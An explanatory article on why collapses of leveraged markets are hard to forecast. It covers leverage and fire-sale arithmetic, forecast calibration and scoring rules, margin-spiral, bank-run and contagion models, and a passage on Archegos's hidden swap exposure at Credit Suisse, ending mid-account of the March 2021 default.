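# Why the collapse of a leveraged market is hard to forecast: base rates, hidden borrowing and the record of predictions

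## Leverage, contagion and what it means to forecast a collapse

Banks, hedge funds and trading firms often borrow to buy far more assets than they could with their own money. Borrowing enlarges their gains in good years but also makes them vulnerable to fairly small falls in price. Occasionally a large firm, or a whole market that runs on borrowed money, fails within days. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, needed a rescue in 1998. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, during a worldwide financial crisis. Both failures surprised most outsiders. A common explanation is that the people who watch such markets routinely underestimate the chance of a sudden collapse. Judging whether that is true requires knowing what they were trying to forecast and how to tell a good forecast of a rare event from a bad one.

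### How a leveraged fund gets into trouble

Leverage is the value of the assets a firm holds divided by its own money, which accountants call equity. If a fund uses 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money to buy shares worth 100, its leverage is 100/20 = 5. If the shares then fall 10%, they are worth 90, the fund still owes 80, and its equity has halved to 10. Its leverage has risen to 90/10 = 9, although it has borrowed nothing more. A further fall of about 11% would now wipe out the fund, compared with 20% at the start.

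Suppose the lender will not accept leverage above 5. The fund then needs 18 of its own money to hold 90 of shares, but it has only 10. The lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral (property pledged against a loan) after the assets behind the loan have lost value. If the fund's investors can provide another 8 at once, the fund pays the loan down to 72 and keeps its shares. If they cannot, the fund must sell 40 of shares to make up for the missing 8 in cash, because 10 of equity supports only 50 of shares at leverage of 5. The proceeds go to the lender.

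Adrian and Shin's *Liquidity and Leverage* (2008) works through an example of the same form and then examines how real borrowers behave. When house prices fall, American households mostly don't sell, and their leverage rises. Commercial banks, in quarterly data from 1963 to 2006, appeared to aim for roughly constant leverage, which already implies selling after a loss. The leverage of securities brokers and dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, rose as their balance sheets grew and fell as they shrank, so after a loss they would sell even more than the fund in the example. Adrian and Shin attribute this to the firms' own risk models, which means that the selling can start without any call from a lender.

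The example assumed that the fund could sell 40 of shares at the going price, but often it cannot. A fire sale is forced selling that pushes the price down, and *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) explains why the price should fall. The buyers who would normally pay most for an asset are in the same business as the seller. They have also borrowed, have just taken the same loss, and may be selling too. That leaves outsiders, who know the asset less well and bid less. The cleanest evidence in the review comes from used aircraft, because the records on each plane are detailed enough to compare similar planes. Airlines in financial distress got 10 to 20% less for their planes than healthy airlines did. With securities, each fall in price may set off new margin calls, which force more selling. Economists have expressed this loop as a formula.

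Contagion is the spread of losses from one firm or market to others, through debts, shared holdings or fear. In the example, if the shares drop 30% before the fund can sell, they fetch 70, and a lender that is owed 80 loses 10. A second fund that owns the same shares takes a loss when the first one sells, and may then face a margin call from a bank that has never dealt with the first fund. Investors in a third fund, who cannot tell what it owns, may ask for their money back. The Bank of Canada describes an extreme version, in which a sharp loss of confidence leads firms to hoard cash or sell assets quickly and the strain spreads to the wider economy. The size of the firm that fails first is a poor guide to the damage. Long-Term Capital Management was small relative to the financial system, as Adrian and Shin point out, and so were the subprime mortgage holdings at the root of the 2008 crisis.

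All of this assumes that somebody can see the 80 of debt. Hidden leverage is borrowing, or exposure equivalent to borrowing, that outsiders or individual lenders cannot see. Suppose the fund also signs a contract under which a bank pays it any gains on another 100 of shares and it pays the bank any losses. Because the fund has not bought those shares, its balance sheet may still show assets of 100 and leverage of 5. But its exposure is now 200 on 20 of its own money, so its true leverage is 10, and a 10% fall would cost it all its equity instead of half. Traders call this synthetic leverage. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, has warned of "very high levels" of it at some hedge funds, according to Hedgeweek's *FSB issues hedge fund synthetic leverage warning*. Ordinary loans can also hide leverage if a fund borrows from several banks and each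 bank knows only about its own loan.

### Fragility, timing and identity

A forecast of collapse can mean that a system is fragile enough for a moderate shock to bring it down, that it will fail by a stated date, or that a named firm will fail. People switch between these claims without noticing, even though their probabilities are very different.

A market can be fragile and still be unlikely to collapse in any given year. In a hypothetical example, a serious shock arrives in 5 years out of 100, and a fragile market collapses in 60% of those shocks. Its chance of collapse in any one year is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. A sturdy market that collapses in only 5% of shocks has a 0.25% chance. The fragile market is twelve times as likely to collapse, so an analyst who calls it fragile is right, but a prediction that it will collapse this year will be wrong 97 times in 100. Even over ten years, the chance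 of a collapse is only about 26% if the odds stay constant. If each collapse causes just one of twenty equally exposed firms to fail, the chance that a particular firm fails this way in a given year is 0.15%.

Central banks build their monitoring around this difference. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, describes shocks as "inherently difficult to predict" and concentrates on vulnerabilities, which the Fed can watch as they build up or recede. The report found that hedge fund leverage was near all-time highs and concentrated in a small number of large funds. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that by the November edition this leverage had reached its highest level since the data began in 2013. These findings are evidence of fragility, but they don't show when a collapse will happen or which fund will fail.

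After the 2008 crisis, Queen Elizabeth II asked economists why nobody had seen it coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied in a letter, *The Global Financial Crisis*, that many people did foresee the crisis but nobody foresaw its exact form, timing or ferocity. "Nobody" is a strong word, since the letter summarised one afternoon's discussion among experts and did not review a record of forecasts. But the investment banks show why it was right to distinguish foreseeing a crisis from foreseeing its details. Lehman's balance sheet for November 2005 put its equity at around 4% of its assets, which Adrian and Shin translate into leverage of about 25. A fall of about 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that equity. In their first draft, of June 2007, Adrian and Shin studied the five big American investment banks as going concerns. By the time they revised it in January 2009, three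 of the five had gone bankrupt or into a distressed takeover, and the other two had become bank holding companies.

Someone might have predicted in June 2007 that these five banks had far too little capital and that one of them, Morgan Stanley, would fail by Christmas. That person would have been right that the banks were fragile but wrong about which would fail and when. All five were still in business at Christmas. Bear Stearns was the first to collapse, in March 2008, and Morgan Stanley survived. Forecasting the failure of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was hard for the same reason, because the forecaster had to be right about both the firm and the date.

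### Base rates and calibration

When nobody can see a shock coming, forecasters can start with history. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of comparable cases, called the reference class, over a defined period. Suppose that 10 of 500 hedge funds failed in one year (again, the figures are invented), which gives a base rate of 2% a year. The forecaster still has to choose the reference class. If 6 of the failures were among the 100 funds with leverage above 5, then a fund with leverage of 9 belongs to both groups, and the base rate is 2% in one and 6% in the other. The funds in the smaller group are more like the fund in question, but the 6% rate is based on only six failures, and one fewer or one more would change it to 5% or 7%.

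Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. In an early check of calibration, the meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Poorly calibrated forecasts can be too high, as these were, or too low.

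Checking forecast probabilities for rare events takes a great many cases. A forecaster who gives each of 50 independent firms a 2% chance of failing expects one failure, but even if the forecast is right, there is a 36% chance of seeing none. If the true figure is 4%, twice the forecast, there is still a 13% chance of no failures, so 50 firms are too few to show whether the forecast was accurate.

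Well-calibrated forecasts can still miss the risk from hidden leverage. Suppose that 10 of 500 funds fail, and that 8 of those failures are among 20 funds with large exposures that outsiders cannot see. An outsider who gives every fund a 2% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated. An insider who could see the exposures would give the 20 funds a 40% chance and the rest about 0.4%. The insider's forecasts would be just as well calibrated but far more useful, and statisticians would call them sharper. The outsider would be astonished when one of the 20 failed, despite having reasoned correctly from the visible facts.

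### Scoring a forecast of 2%

To compare forecasters one needs a number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. The two most common are penalties, so lower is better. Code the outcome y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the stated probability. The Brier score is the squared gap, (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. For a forecast of 2%, followed by a collapse, they come to:

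- Brier score: (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, where the worst possible score is 1.
- Logarithmic score, with natural logarithms: −log 0.02 = 3.91, where there is no worst possible score.

Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, "collapse" and "no collapse", so scores run from 0 to 2. On that scale the same forecast scores 1.92. Both versions appear in published work, so readers have to check which one a score uses.

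Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call such rules strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, if the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

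The table gives the penalties for four forecasters. The columns headed "average" assume that collapses really do happen in 2% of cases.

| Stated probability | Brier, collapse | Brier, no collapse | Brier, average | Log, collapse | Log, no collapse | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0200 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
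| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0260 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.149 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |

The day after a collapse, the forecaster who said 50% looks by far the best of the four. Over the long run, however, that forecaster's average Brier score is more than twelve times worse than that of the forecaster who said 2%. The average Brier score barely separates 2% from "never" (0.0196 against 0.0200), while under the logarithmic score a single collapse gives the forecaster who said "never" an infinite penalty. Separating the two so little is a weakness of the Brier score for rare disasters, because the difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" is often the one that matters to a lender.

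### The claim that observers underestimate collapses

The claim is that observers routinely underestimate the chance of sudden collapses. A set of forecasts would support it if they were recorded beforehand, covered firms or markets that weren't chosen for what later happened to them, and gave a 2% chance to events that happened, say, 5% of the time. It would also help the claim if lenders had charged too little over many years to cover their losses from collapses. Stated probabilities that matched or exceeded the actual frequencies, as the old rain forecasts did, would count against it, as would a long run of warnings with no collapse within the stated period.

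The claim may also hold for only some kinds of forecast. Besley and Hennessy offer a version that is mainly about contagion, in which people may have been right to see each individual risk as small even though the risk to the whole system was vast. For example, if two banks each have a 2% chance of failing in a year and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same year once in 2,500 years on average. If they hold the same assets and always fail together, both will fail once in 50 years. A forecaster who was right about each bank but wrongly assumed that their failures were independent could therefore underestimate the chance of both failing by a factor of 50.

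A list of famous collapses that took everyone by surprise cannot show that the forecasts were bad, because an event with a 2% chance should still happen one time in fifty. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who used everything that was knowable, with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every ideal forecast. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Grading forecasters only after disasters therefore rewards those who always predict one. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast and never by the outcome. For collapses, that means finding every firm that got a 2% forecast, including those still in business.

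## Models of margin spirals, runs and networks

A forecaster who gives a firm a 2% chance of failing might derive that number from theory. Economists have built detailed models of how borrowed money turns a small loss into a collapse. Most of these models concern forced selling, runs by depositors and lenders, or chains of debt between firms. They explain well why collapses are sudden, but they help an outsider predict one only if the outsider can observe the models' inputs.

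### Margin spirals

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models a market in which sellers arrive before buyers. Traders with borrowed money buy from the early sellers and wait for the late buyers. Their lenders demand a margin on each share that the price drop should exceed only about one time in a hundred. When a wave of selling pushes the price down, a lender who knows that buyers are coming can accept a smaller margin because the shares are a bargain. But a lender who sees only the price can't tell a temporary glut from bad news, so they expect bigger swings and demand a larger margin.

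In their worked example, a share's price starts at 130, its underlying value drops to 120, and the traders have 900 of their own money. Lenders who judge by price alone raise the margin from about 23 a share to about 30 after a fall of 10. The market can then settle at 120, where the traders absorb all the selling, or at about 94, where higher margins prevent them from doing so. The share, the sellers and the traders' wealth are the same in both cases. If the traders lose 150 on other business, the market can settle only at a price far below 120.

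Traders also lose money on any shares they already hold when prices fall. These losses and rising margins then reinforce each other, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that their combined damage is greater than the sum of their separate effects. They write the total as an infinite series in which each term represents one cycle of the loop.

A simpler model, in which a fund always returns to a target leverage L, makes the loop easy to calculate. The amount that the fund must sell after a loss follows in three steps:

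1. A fund with assets A has equity of A/L. A fall of r costs it rA, which leaves assets of A − rA and equity of A/L − rA.
2. At leverage L it can hold only L times its remaining equity, which comes to A − LrA.
3. It therefore sells the difference, (L − 1)rA. With L = 5, r = 10% and A = 100, that is the 40 from the earlier example.

If each unit of money raised by selling lowers the price by a fraction λ, the sales cause a second fall of λ(L − 1)rA, which is λ(L − 1)A times the first. If one treats A as constant, every later fall is the same multiple of the one before it. This multiple is the feedback factor, f. The falls shrink and add up to r/(1 − f) when f is below 1, but they don't shrink when f is 1 or more.

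Suppose, using invented numbers, that λA is 0.2, so selling the whole holding would lower the price by 20%. An outsider who believes L is 3 gets a factor of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and expects the total fall to be about 1.7 times the first shock. If L is really 6, the factor is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and according to the formula the fall does not settle.

| Leverage | Feedback factor | Total fall after a first fall of 1%, by the formula | The same, allowing for shrinking holdings |
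|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.25% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 1.0 | does not settle | 6.3% |

The last column corrects the approximation by accounting for the shares the fund has already sold. Because the fund has less left to sell, the selling set off by a small shock eventually stops even at leverage of 6, in this case after the fund has sold more than a quarter of its shares. The outsider who believed leverage was 3 is still wrong by a factor of nearly four. Underestimating leverage by one also produces a larger error when leverage is higher. Assuming 2 when the true figure is 3 changes the answer by less than half a percentage point, while assuming 5 when it is 6 changes it by 2.5 points.

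Leverage is only one of the unknowns. The value of A has to include the holdings of every fund that would sell the same shares for the same reason, and λ has to describe the market during the panic. Models of this kind usually cover many banks and securities at once, as the reviews *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) and *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) explain. In a version by Cont and Schaanning, a bank doesn't have to sell until losses raise its leverage to the regulatory maximum, so an outsider would need to know how close each bank is to that limit.

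*A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) also finds a threshold, under the assumption that the first shares sold move the price most. A fund's leverage then rises at the start of any sale, even though the fund is shedding assets. The fund can repay its debt by selling only if its leverage, multiplied by the price fall that selling everything would cause, is below 1.5. At leverage of 9, the largest price fall it can survive is about 17%, and at leverage of 3 it is 50%.

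Past prices are a poor guide to these quantities, because borrowing can make a market calmer before making it more volatile. In the simulated markets of *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), funds below their leverage limit buy when the price falls, which dampens the swings. Once they reach the limit, they have to sell when the price falls, which amplifies volatility by a factor of the form 1/(1 − f). An outsider who estimated the funds' effect from calm months would conclude that they steadied the market.

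Even a fund's own managers may lack information they need. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, Long-Term Capital Management had estimated that in a severe crisis lenders would raise the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages from 2% to 10%, and it had arranged many loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Other firms with similar strategies faced higher margins, the spiral escalated, and the fund could no longer finance its positions. An analyst who had read only its loan contracts would have been reassured. Lenders can be just as poorly informed. The banks that lent to Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021, did not initially know how much it had borrowed elsewhere.

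Some evidence suggests that real lenders behave like the ones who see only prices. During the stock market crash of October 1987, the margin on a share-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. By the end of trading on October 19, thirteen of the firms responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left. These examples make the mechanism believable, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen took them from famous crises, so the examples don't show how often margins rise and no spiral follows.

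### Runs

A bank can fail without breaching any leverage limit if enough depositors want their money at once. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* that ordinary deposit contracts, which let people withdraw on demand, allow more than one stable outcome, one of which is a run.

Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, which lends out all 100 (the figures are invented). The loans double in value after two years, but if the bank calls them in after one year, it gets back only what it lent. The bank promises 1.2 to anyone who withdraws after one year. If 25 people withdraw then, the bank pays them 30 in total, the remaining 70 grows to 140, and the other 75 depositors get about 1.87 each, more than the 1.2 they would have got by withdrawing early. But if everyone else tries to withdraw after one year, the money runs out after 83 people, and a depositor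 who waits gets nothing. With these figures, waiting is better only if fewer than two-thirds of the depositors withdraw early.

The bank and its loans are identical whether or not the depositors run, so an outsider with a perfect copy of the accounts could not tell which outcome to expect without also knowing what the depositors expect of one another. The model also does not give the probability of a run, as Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) point out in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*.

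Goldstein and Pauzner derived the probability of a bank run using global games, a method Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin had earlier applied to currency crises. They assume that each depositor receives a private and slightly inaccurate signal about the bank's investments. Whatever the others do, depositors with terrible signals withdraw and those with excellent signals wait. Someone whose signal is just better than terrible realises that many others have probably seen worse, and withdraws as well. That gives a depositor with a slightly better signal a reason to withdraw, and so on up the scale. The same reasoning leads depositors with signals just below excellent to wait, and so on down the scale, until the two chains meet at a single cut-off. Depositors withdraw if their signals fall below it and wait otherwise, so anyone who knows the odds of good and bad investments can calculate the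 chance of a run.

This helps a forecaster a great deal, because the run now depends on things outsiders can study. In *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, which adapts the method, the cut-off depends on the deposit contract, the bank's balance sheet and its profitability. But Elamin argues in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment* that the best contract a bank could offer in Goldstein and Pauzner's setting might not be vulnerable to runs at all. The forecaster therefore has to use the contract the bank actually offers, rather than assume it chose the best one.

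The cut-off also makes the outcome very sensitive to small differences. Suppose that depositors run if they think the bank's loans would fetch less than 90 cents on the dollar, and that their private estimates are accurate to within half a cent. If the loans are worth 91 cents, only depositors who need the cash withdraw, but at 89 cents everyone does. An analyst who thinks that any value from 86 to 96 cents is equally likely should put the chance of a run at about 40%, and can't improve on that estimate without better data. A run may follow a fall of only two cents in the value of the loans, and outsiders will see no obvious cause.

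The single cut-off depends on depositors having mostly private information. Morris and Shin showed that when people also share a public signal that is precise enough compared with their private ones, the cut-off can disappear and more than one outcome becomes possible again. A published forecast is a public signal. Depositors know that others can see it too, so even one who trusts the bank may withdraw for fear that other readers will.

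A forecast can cause the run it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run this year, but the chance jumps to 90% if a respected forecaster publishes any figure above 20%. Across many such banks, runs would occur at 5% of those given a 5% forecast and 90% of those given a 90% forecast. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and the forecaster's choice between them would determine the risk of a run.

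A forecast can also prevent the collapse it predicts. Suppose the chance of collapse is 30%, but the central bank will lend if a published forecast is 10% or more, and that lending cuts the chance to 3%. No published forecast can then be right, because one of 10% or more lowers the chance to 3%, and a lower one leaves it at 30%. A forecast of 30% helps by prompting the central bank to lend, but 97 times out of 100 no collapse will follow within the stated period, and the forecast will be recorded as a false alarm.

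A public forecast of a run can help cause one, a problem Brier's rain forecasters did not have. How much this matters depends on the forecast's audience. A central bank's public warning about a named bank might well start a run, whereas an estimate from a few dozen hobbyists probably would not. But customers who might withdraw their money do pay attention to public statements, as FTX's customers did in November 2022.

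### Networks of debt

Network models describe how losses spread through debts between firms. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 identical banks. Each held 80% of its assets in outside investments such as mortgages and 20% in loans to other banks, with equity equal to 4% of its assets. Gai and Kapadia then wiped out one bank's outside assets, as a huge fraud might, and assumed its lenders recovered nothing.

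What happens next depends on how many borrowers each bank has. A bank that has lent equally to four others has 5% of its assets with each, so a single default uses up its equity and it fails. A bank that has lent equally to eight has 2.5% with each, so it can survive one default but not two. Extra links therefore make it harder for contagion to start, but once it starts, they make it more likely that a surviving bank has lent to two or more failed ones.

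The failure spread to more than 5% of the network about 80% of the time when banks had three or four borrowers on average. When they had more than eight, it spread at most five times in 1,000 trials, but every bank failed each time. The initial shock in those few trials was no different from the shock in the rest.

An outsider would have trouble noticing this danger. A five in 1,000 chance that 1,000 banks fail works out to an average of five failures, which sounds harmless. History may also sound reassuring, because if each isolated bank failure has a 0.5% chance of spreading, there is a 61% chance that 100 of them will pass without contagion. Gai and Kapadia (2010) applied this lesson to the financial crisis in a later version of the paper, arguing that the system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was no reliable guide to what would follow. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi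 (2011) similarly found that dense links make the system safer when losses are small, by sharing them out, but help large losses to spread.

Economists disagree about how much damage debts between banks do by themselves. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, compared networks of banks with the same banks without the debts between them, and found that the network usually added only modest losses. One of their examples shows why. A bank at the hub of a small network has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four other banks. A loss of 10 wipes out the hub's equity, but the other banks have equity of 5 each, so they stay solvent unless the hub repays less than half of what it owes. That would take a loss of more than 80, over half of the hub's outside assets. A loss that large, from a collapse in house prices for example,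 would probably hit the other four banks directly as well.

According to Glasserman and Young, a failing bank does the most harm through its debts if it is large, highly leveraged, and owes a high share of those debts to other financial firms. An outsider can estimate all three without knowing who has lent to whom. Liberty Street Economics (2019), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, therefore used their method to calculate an upper limit on such losses for the whole American financial system. The limit is useful for judging how fragile the system is, but not for identifying which banks would fail.

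In the standard form of the model that Glasserman and Young built on, a default destroys nothing and only decides who bears the loss. Joseph Stiglitz, an economist at Columbia University, argues in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (2017) that such models can't measure the consequences of a systemic failure, because real bankruptcies are expensive. Glasserman and Young did add bankruptcy costs, and found that the costs had to be quite large to make an appreciable difference.

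The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Glasserman and Young accept that contagion can do harm. They think that most of the harm comes from fire sales, frozen credit and lost confidence. They cite an estimate from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, that about a third of financial firms' losses on their dealings with one another in 2007–2009 came from actual defaults. The other two-thirds came from writing down claims on firms that had become more likely to default.

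Banks can lose confidence for sensible reasons. *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (2013), by Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek, describes banks that know whom they have lent to, but not whom those borrowers have lent to. This hardly matters until a default becomes possible somewhere. Then a healthy bank can't rule out that the loss will reach it through two or three others, so it keeps its cash and refuses to buy assets it would normally want. Prices fall and the trouble spreads. An outsider with a complete record of the debts might correctly see that most of the banks were safe, but still miss the collapse by failing to foresee that banks without that record would panic.

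### Guessing who owes what

Most outsiders don't know which banks have lent to which. *Efficient Monte Carlo Valuation of Corporate Bonds in Financial Networks* (2026) reconstructs the loans between 36 European banks because data on individual loans were unavailable. The usual method, called maximum entropy, takes each bank's total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them, and spreads the loans as evenly as those totals allow. *Budgeted Robust Intervention Design for Financial Networks with Common Asset Exposures* (2026) uses this method for 107 banks and defends the result as the least biased network that fits the totals.

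The least biased estimate of who lent to whom can still be inaccurate. Suppose a bank with equity of 4 has lent 12 in total, and there are six possible borrowers. Spreading the loans evenly assigns 2 to each, so no single default could wipe out the bank's equity. If the bank actually lent all 12 to one borrower, that borrower's default could cause the bank to lose three times its equity.

Mistrulli (2011), in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, had records of the actual loans between all Italian banks, so he could test the method by simulating failures on both the real network and the evenly spread one. The even version usually understated contagion, but it sometimes overstated it, depending on the pattern of loans, the banks' capital and how much lenders recovered after a default. An outsider therefore can't correct the estimate by adding a fixed safety margin.

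The errors are worst in predicting which banks will fail. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) found that estimates of system-wide risk from balance sheets alone were usually compatible with estimates from the observed network, but a bank's position in the network typically made it more or less risky than its balance sheet implied. Even the system-wide estimates were significantly wrong in turbulent periods, when people most want a forecast, including the period after Lehman's default. Position also mattered in *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026), which uses supervisors' detailed records for the euro area. In its simulations, large cascades came from a small subset of banks, and size alone did not determine which ones.

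An outsider who knew who had lent to whom could still be wrong about the terms of the loans. Stefano Battiston, Stiglitz and three colleagues studied this problem in 2016. Their main result concerns the recovery rate, which is the share of a loan that the lender gets back after a default. FINEXUS's *PNAS Publication* (2016), a summary from Battiston's research centre in Zurich, explains that small errors about this rate multiply along chains of banks. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst assumes each bank in a chain passes on 50% of the loss it receives, but the true figure is 60%, a fifth higher. After three steps, 21.6% of the original loss arrives, nearly three-quarters more than the 12.5% the analyst expected.

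The shape of the network determines how fast the errors grow. Battiston and his colleagues compared how strongly an error in the recovery rate affects the estimated probability of a systemic default when three banks form a star (one bank lends to the other two), a chain or a ring. The sensitivity depends on the banks' exposure to one another, relative to equity, divided by the largest loss they could suffer on outside assets. When this ratio is above 1, which the researchers consider realistic, doubling it doubles the sensitivity in the star, quadruples it in the chain and multiplies it by eight in the ring.

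Secrecy hides the links between banks and also gives a bank a reason to add risk where lenders can't see it. Stiglitz argues that lenders who can't see a bank's links will judge it by the average of similar banks, much as the outsider in the earlier example gave every fund the same 2% chance of failure. A bank that takes on more links then pays no more to borrow.

### Where the shocks come from

None of these models can show how often a collapse happens, because the modeller supplies the shock in each of them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen reduce their traders' wealth by 150. Gai and Kapadia wipe out the assets of a randomly chosen bank. Goldstein and Pauzner come closest to a forecast, but the chance of a run they calculate depends on the odds they assume for the bank's investments. Doubling the assumed chance that loans will be worth less than the cut-off also doubles the calculated chance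 of a run.

Gai and Kapadia also infer from the rarity of contagious crises in developed countries that real financial systems lie in or beyond the part of their model where contagion is very unlikely but affects nearly every bank when it happens. This may be right, but it uses the historical frequency of crises to choose the model's settings, so that frequency can't also be used to test the model. Their figure of at most five in 1,000 is also a rate per failed bank. To convert it to a yearly rate, a forecaster needs to know how many banks fail in a typical year, which has to come from historical records.

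## Investigations of leverage spread across several lenders

Outsiders seldom have the figures to run these models while a fund is still in business. After a collapse, investigators can read the banks' internal documents and work out what each bank knew at the time. One of the most detailed inquiries of this kind concerns Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang and defaulted on its obligations to several banks in March 2021.

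### How swaps keep a position out of sight

Hedge funds usually borrow from prime brokers, which are banks that lend to them, hold their assets and carry out their trades. Archegos also built up synthetic leverage, using contracts called total return swaps. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's board, gives the example of a client who has $5,000 and wants exposure to $25,000 of shares. Repeating the trade at several banks hides the total:

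1. The client hands the bank $5,000 as initial margin and signs a swap on $25,000 of shares. If the shares rise to $28,000, the bank owes the client $3,000. If they fall to $22,000, the client owes the bank $3,000. The client also pays interest.
2. The bank does not want to bet on the shares itself, so it buys $25,000 of them. Its gains and losses on these shares cancel out what it pays and receives under the swap.
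3. The bank now owns the shares and the client owns none. The client does not have to report the swap publicly. Archegos had even less to disclose than a hedge fund, because it was a family office (a firm that invests one family's money) and was exempt from many of the reporting rules.
4. The client signs similar swaps with other banks. Each bank records its own contract and its own shares, and none has a record of the total.

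The client's leverage is 5, just as if it had borrowed $20,000 and bought the shares. Suppose five banks each hold 4% of a company's shares because of swaps with the same client. The client has exposure to 20% of the company but is not listed as a shareholder. Each bank may expect to sell its 4% within a week or so if the client defaults, but all five will be selling at once.

Swaps can also become riskier for the bank while the client is making money. In Credit Suisse's example, if the shares rise from $25,000 to $30,000, the bank owes the client the $5,000 gain. If the initial margin stays at $5,000, it covers 16.7% of the position instead of 20%, and the leverage the bank provides rises from 5 to 6. Archegos's swaps at Credit Suisse worked this way and ran for about two years without a reset.

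### Archegos and Credit Suisse

Hwang's earlier hedge fund, Tiger Asia, settled allegations of insider trading in 2012 and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. It then returned its outside investors' money and became Archegos, with about $500 million. Credit Suisse kept it as a client. The bank required an initial margin of about 20% on Archegos's swaps until 2019, when Archegos asked for better terms and said another broker required less. Credit Suisse cut the margin to 7.5%.

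The bank had some grounds for lowering the margin. Archegos's swaps at the time were mainly bets that shares would fall, which partly offset the shares it had bought with ordinary loans. The bank calculated that its combined margin was almost three times what it stood to lose in a severe crash. It also kept the right to demand more margin on any holding that grew too large to sell easily, though it never used that right. During 2020 Archegos switched to using swaps, at the new, lower margin, to bet that shares would rise. By September its positions at the bank had reached $9.5 billion, more than three-quarters of them bets on rising prices, and the average margin on its swaps was 5.9%.

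The bank ran regular stress tests to estimate its exposure if markets fell sharply, and set a $250 million limit on that exposure for Archegos. Archegos exceeded the limit almost every week from July 2020 until it defaulted.

| Date | What Credit Suisse could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Archegos's own money had fallen from about $3.5 billion to $2 billion since February, which gave the bank the right to end the swaps | Kept the swaps |
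| July 2020 | Stress-test exposure of $828 million, more than three times the limit | Discussed a new margin system, which came to nothing |
| September 2020 | Exposure nearly twice the limit, even under a milder test | Discussed Archegos at a new oversight committee, which set no deadline |
| December 2020 | Archegos's five largest holdings were worth 175% of its own money | Left the margin on old swaps unchanged |
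| January 2021 | Archegos estimated that selling everything would take two weeks to a month | Lowered its credit rating, but doubled the stress-test limit to $500 million |
| February 2021 | The rules for Archegos's ordinary loans would require $3 billion more margin on its swaps | Proposed gentler rules requiring $1.3 billion, which Archegos ignored |
| March 8, 2021 | Swap exposure of $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next-largest client | Planned to ask for $250 million if the talks stalled |
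| March 11–19, 2021 | Archegos still had not accepted the proposed rules | Paid Archegos $2.4 billion of collateral that it asked to have back |

The bank did get $500 million of extra initial margin in February, but most of it was money that Archegos already had on deposit there. The $2.4 billion was more than the contracts required, so Archegos was entitled to it, although two of the bank's departments had to approve the payments and did. On March 12 the bank renewed $13 billion of swaps for another two years, most of them at the old 7.5% margin and apparently by mistake.

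Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, fell 6.7% on Monday, March 22, and kept falling. On Wednesday another large holding, Tencent Music, fell 20%. Credit Suisse told Archegos that evening to expect a margin call of about $2.7 billion the next day, and Archegos replied that it could not meet that call or those from its other brokers. The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer were told the same evening, and neither could recall hearing of Archegos before.

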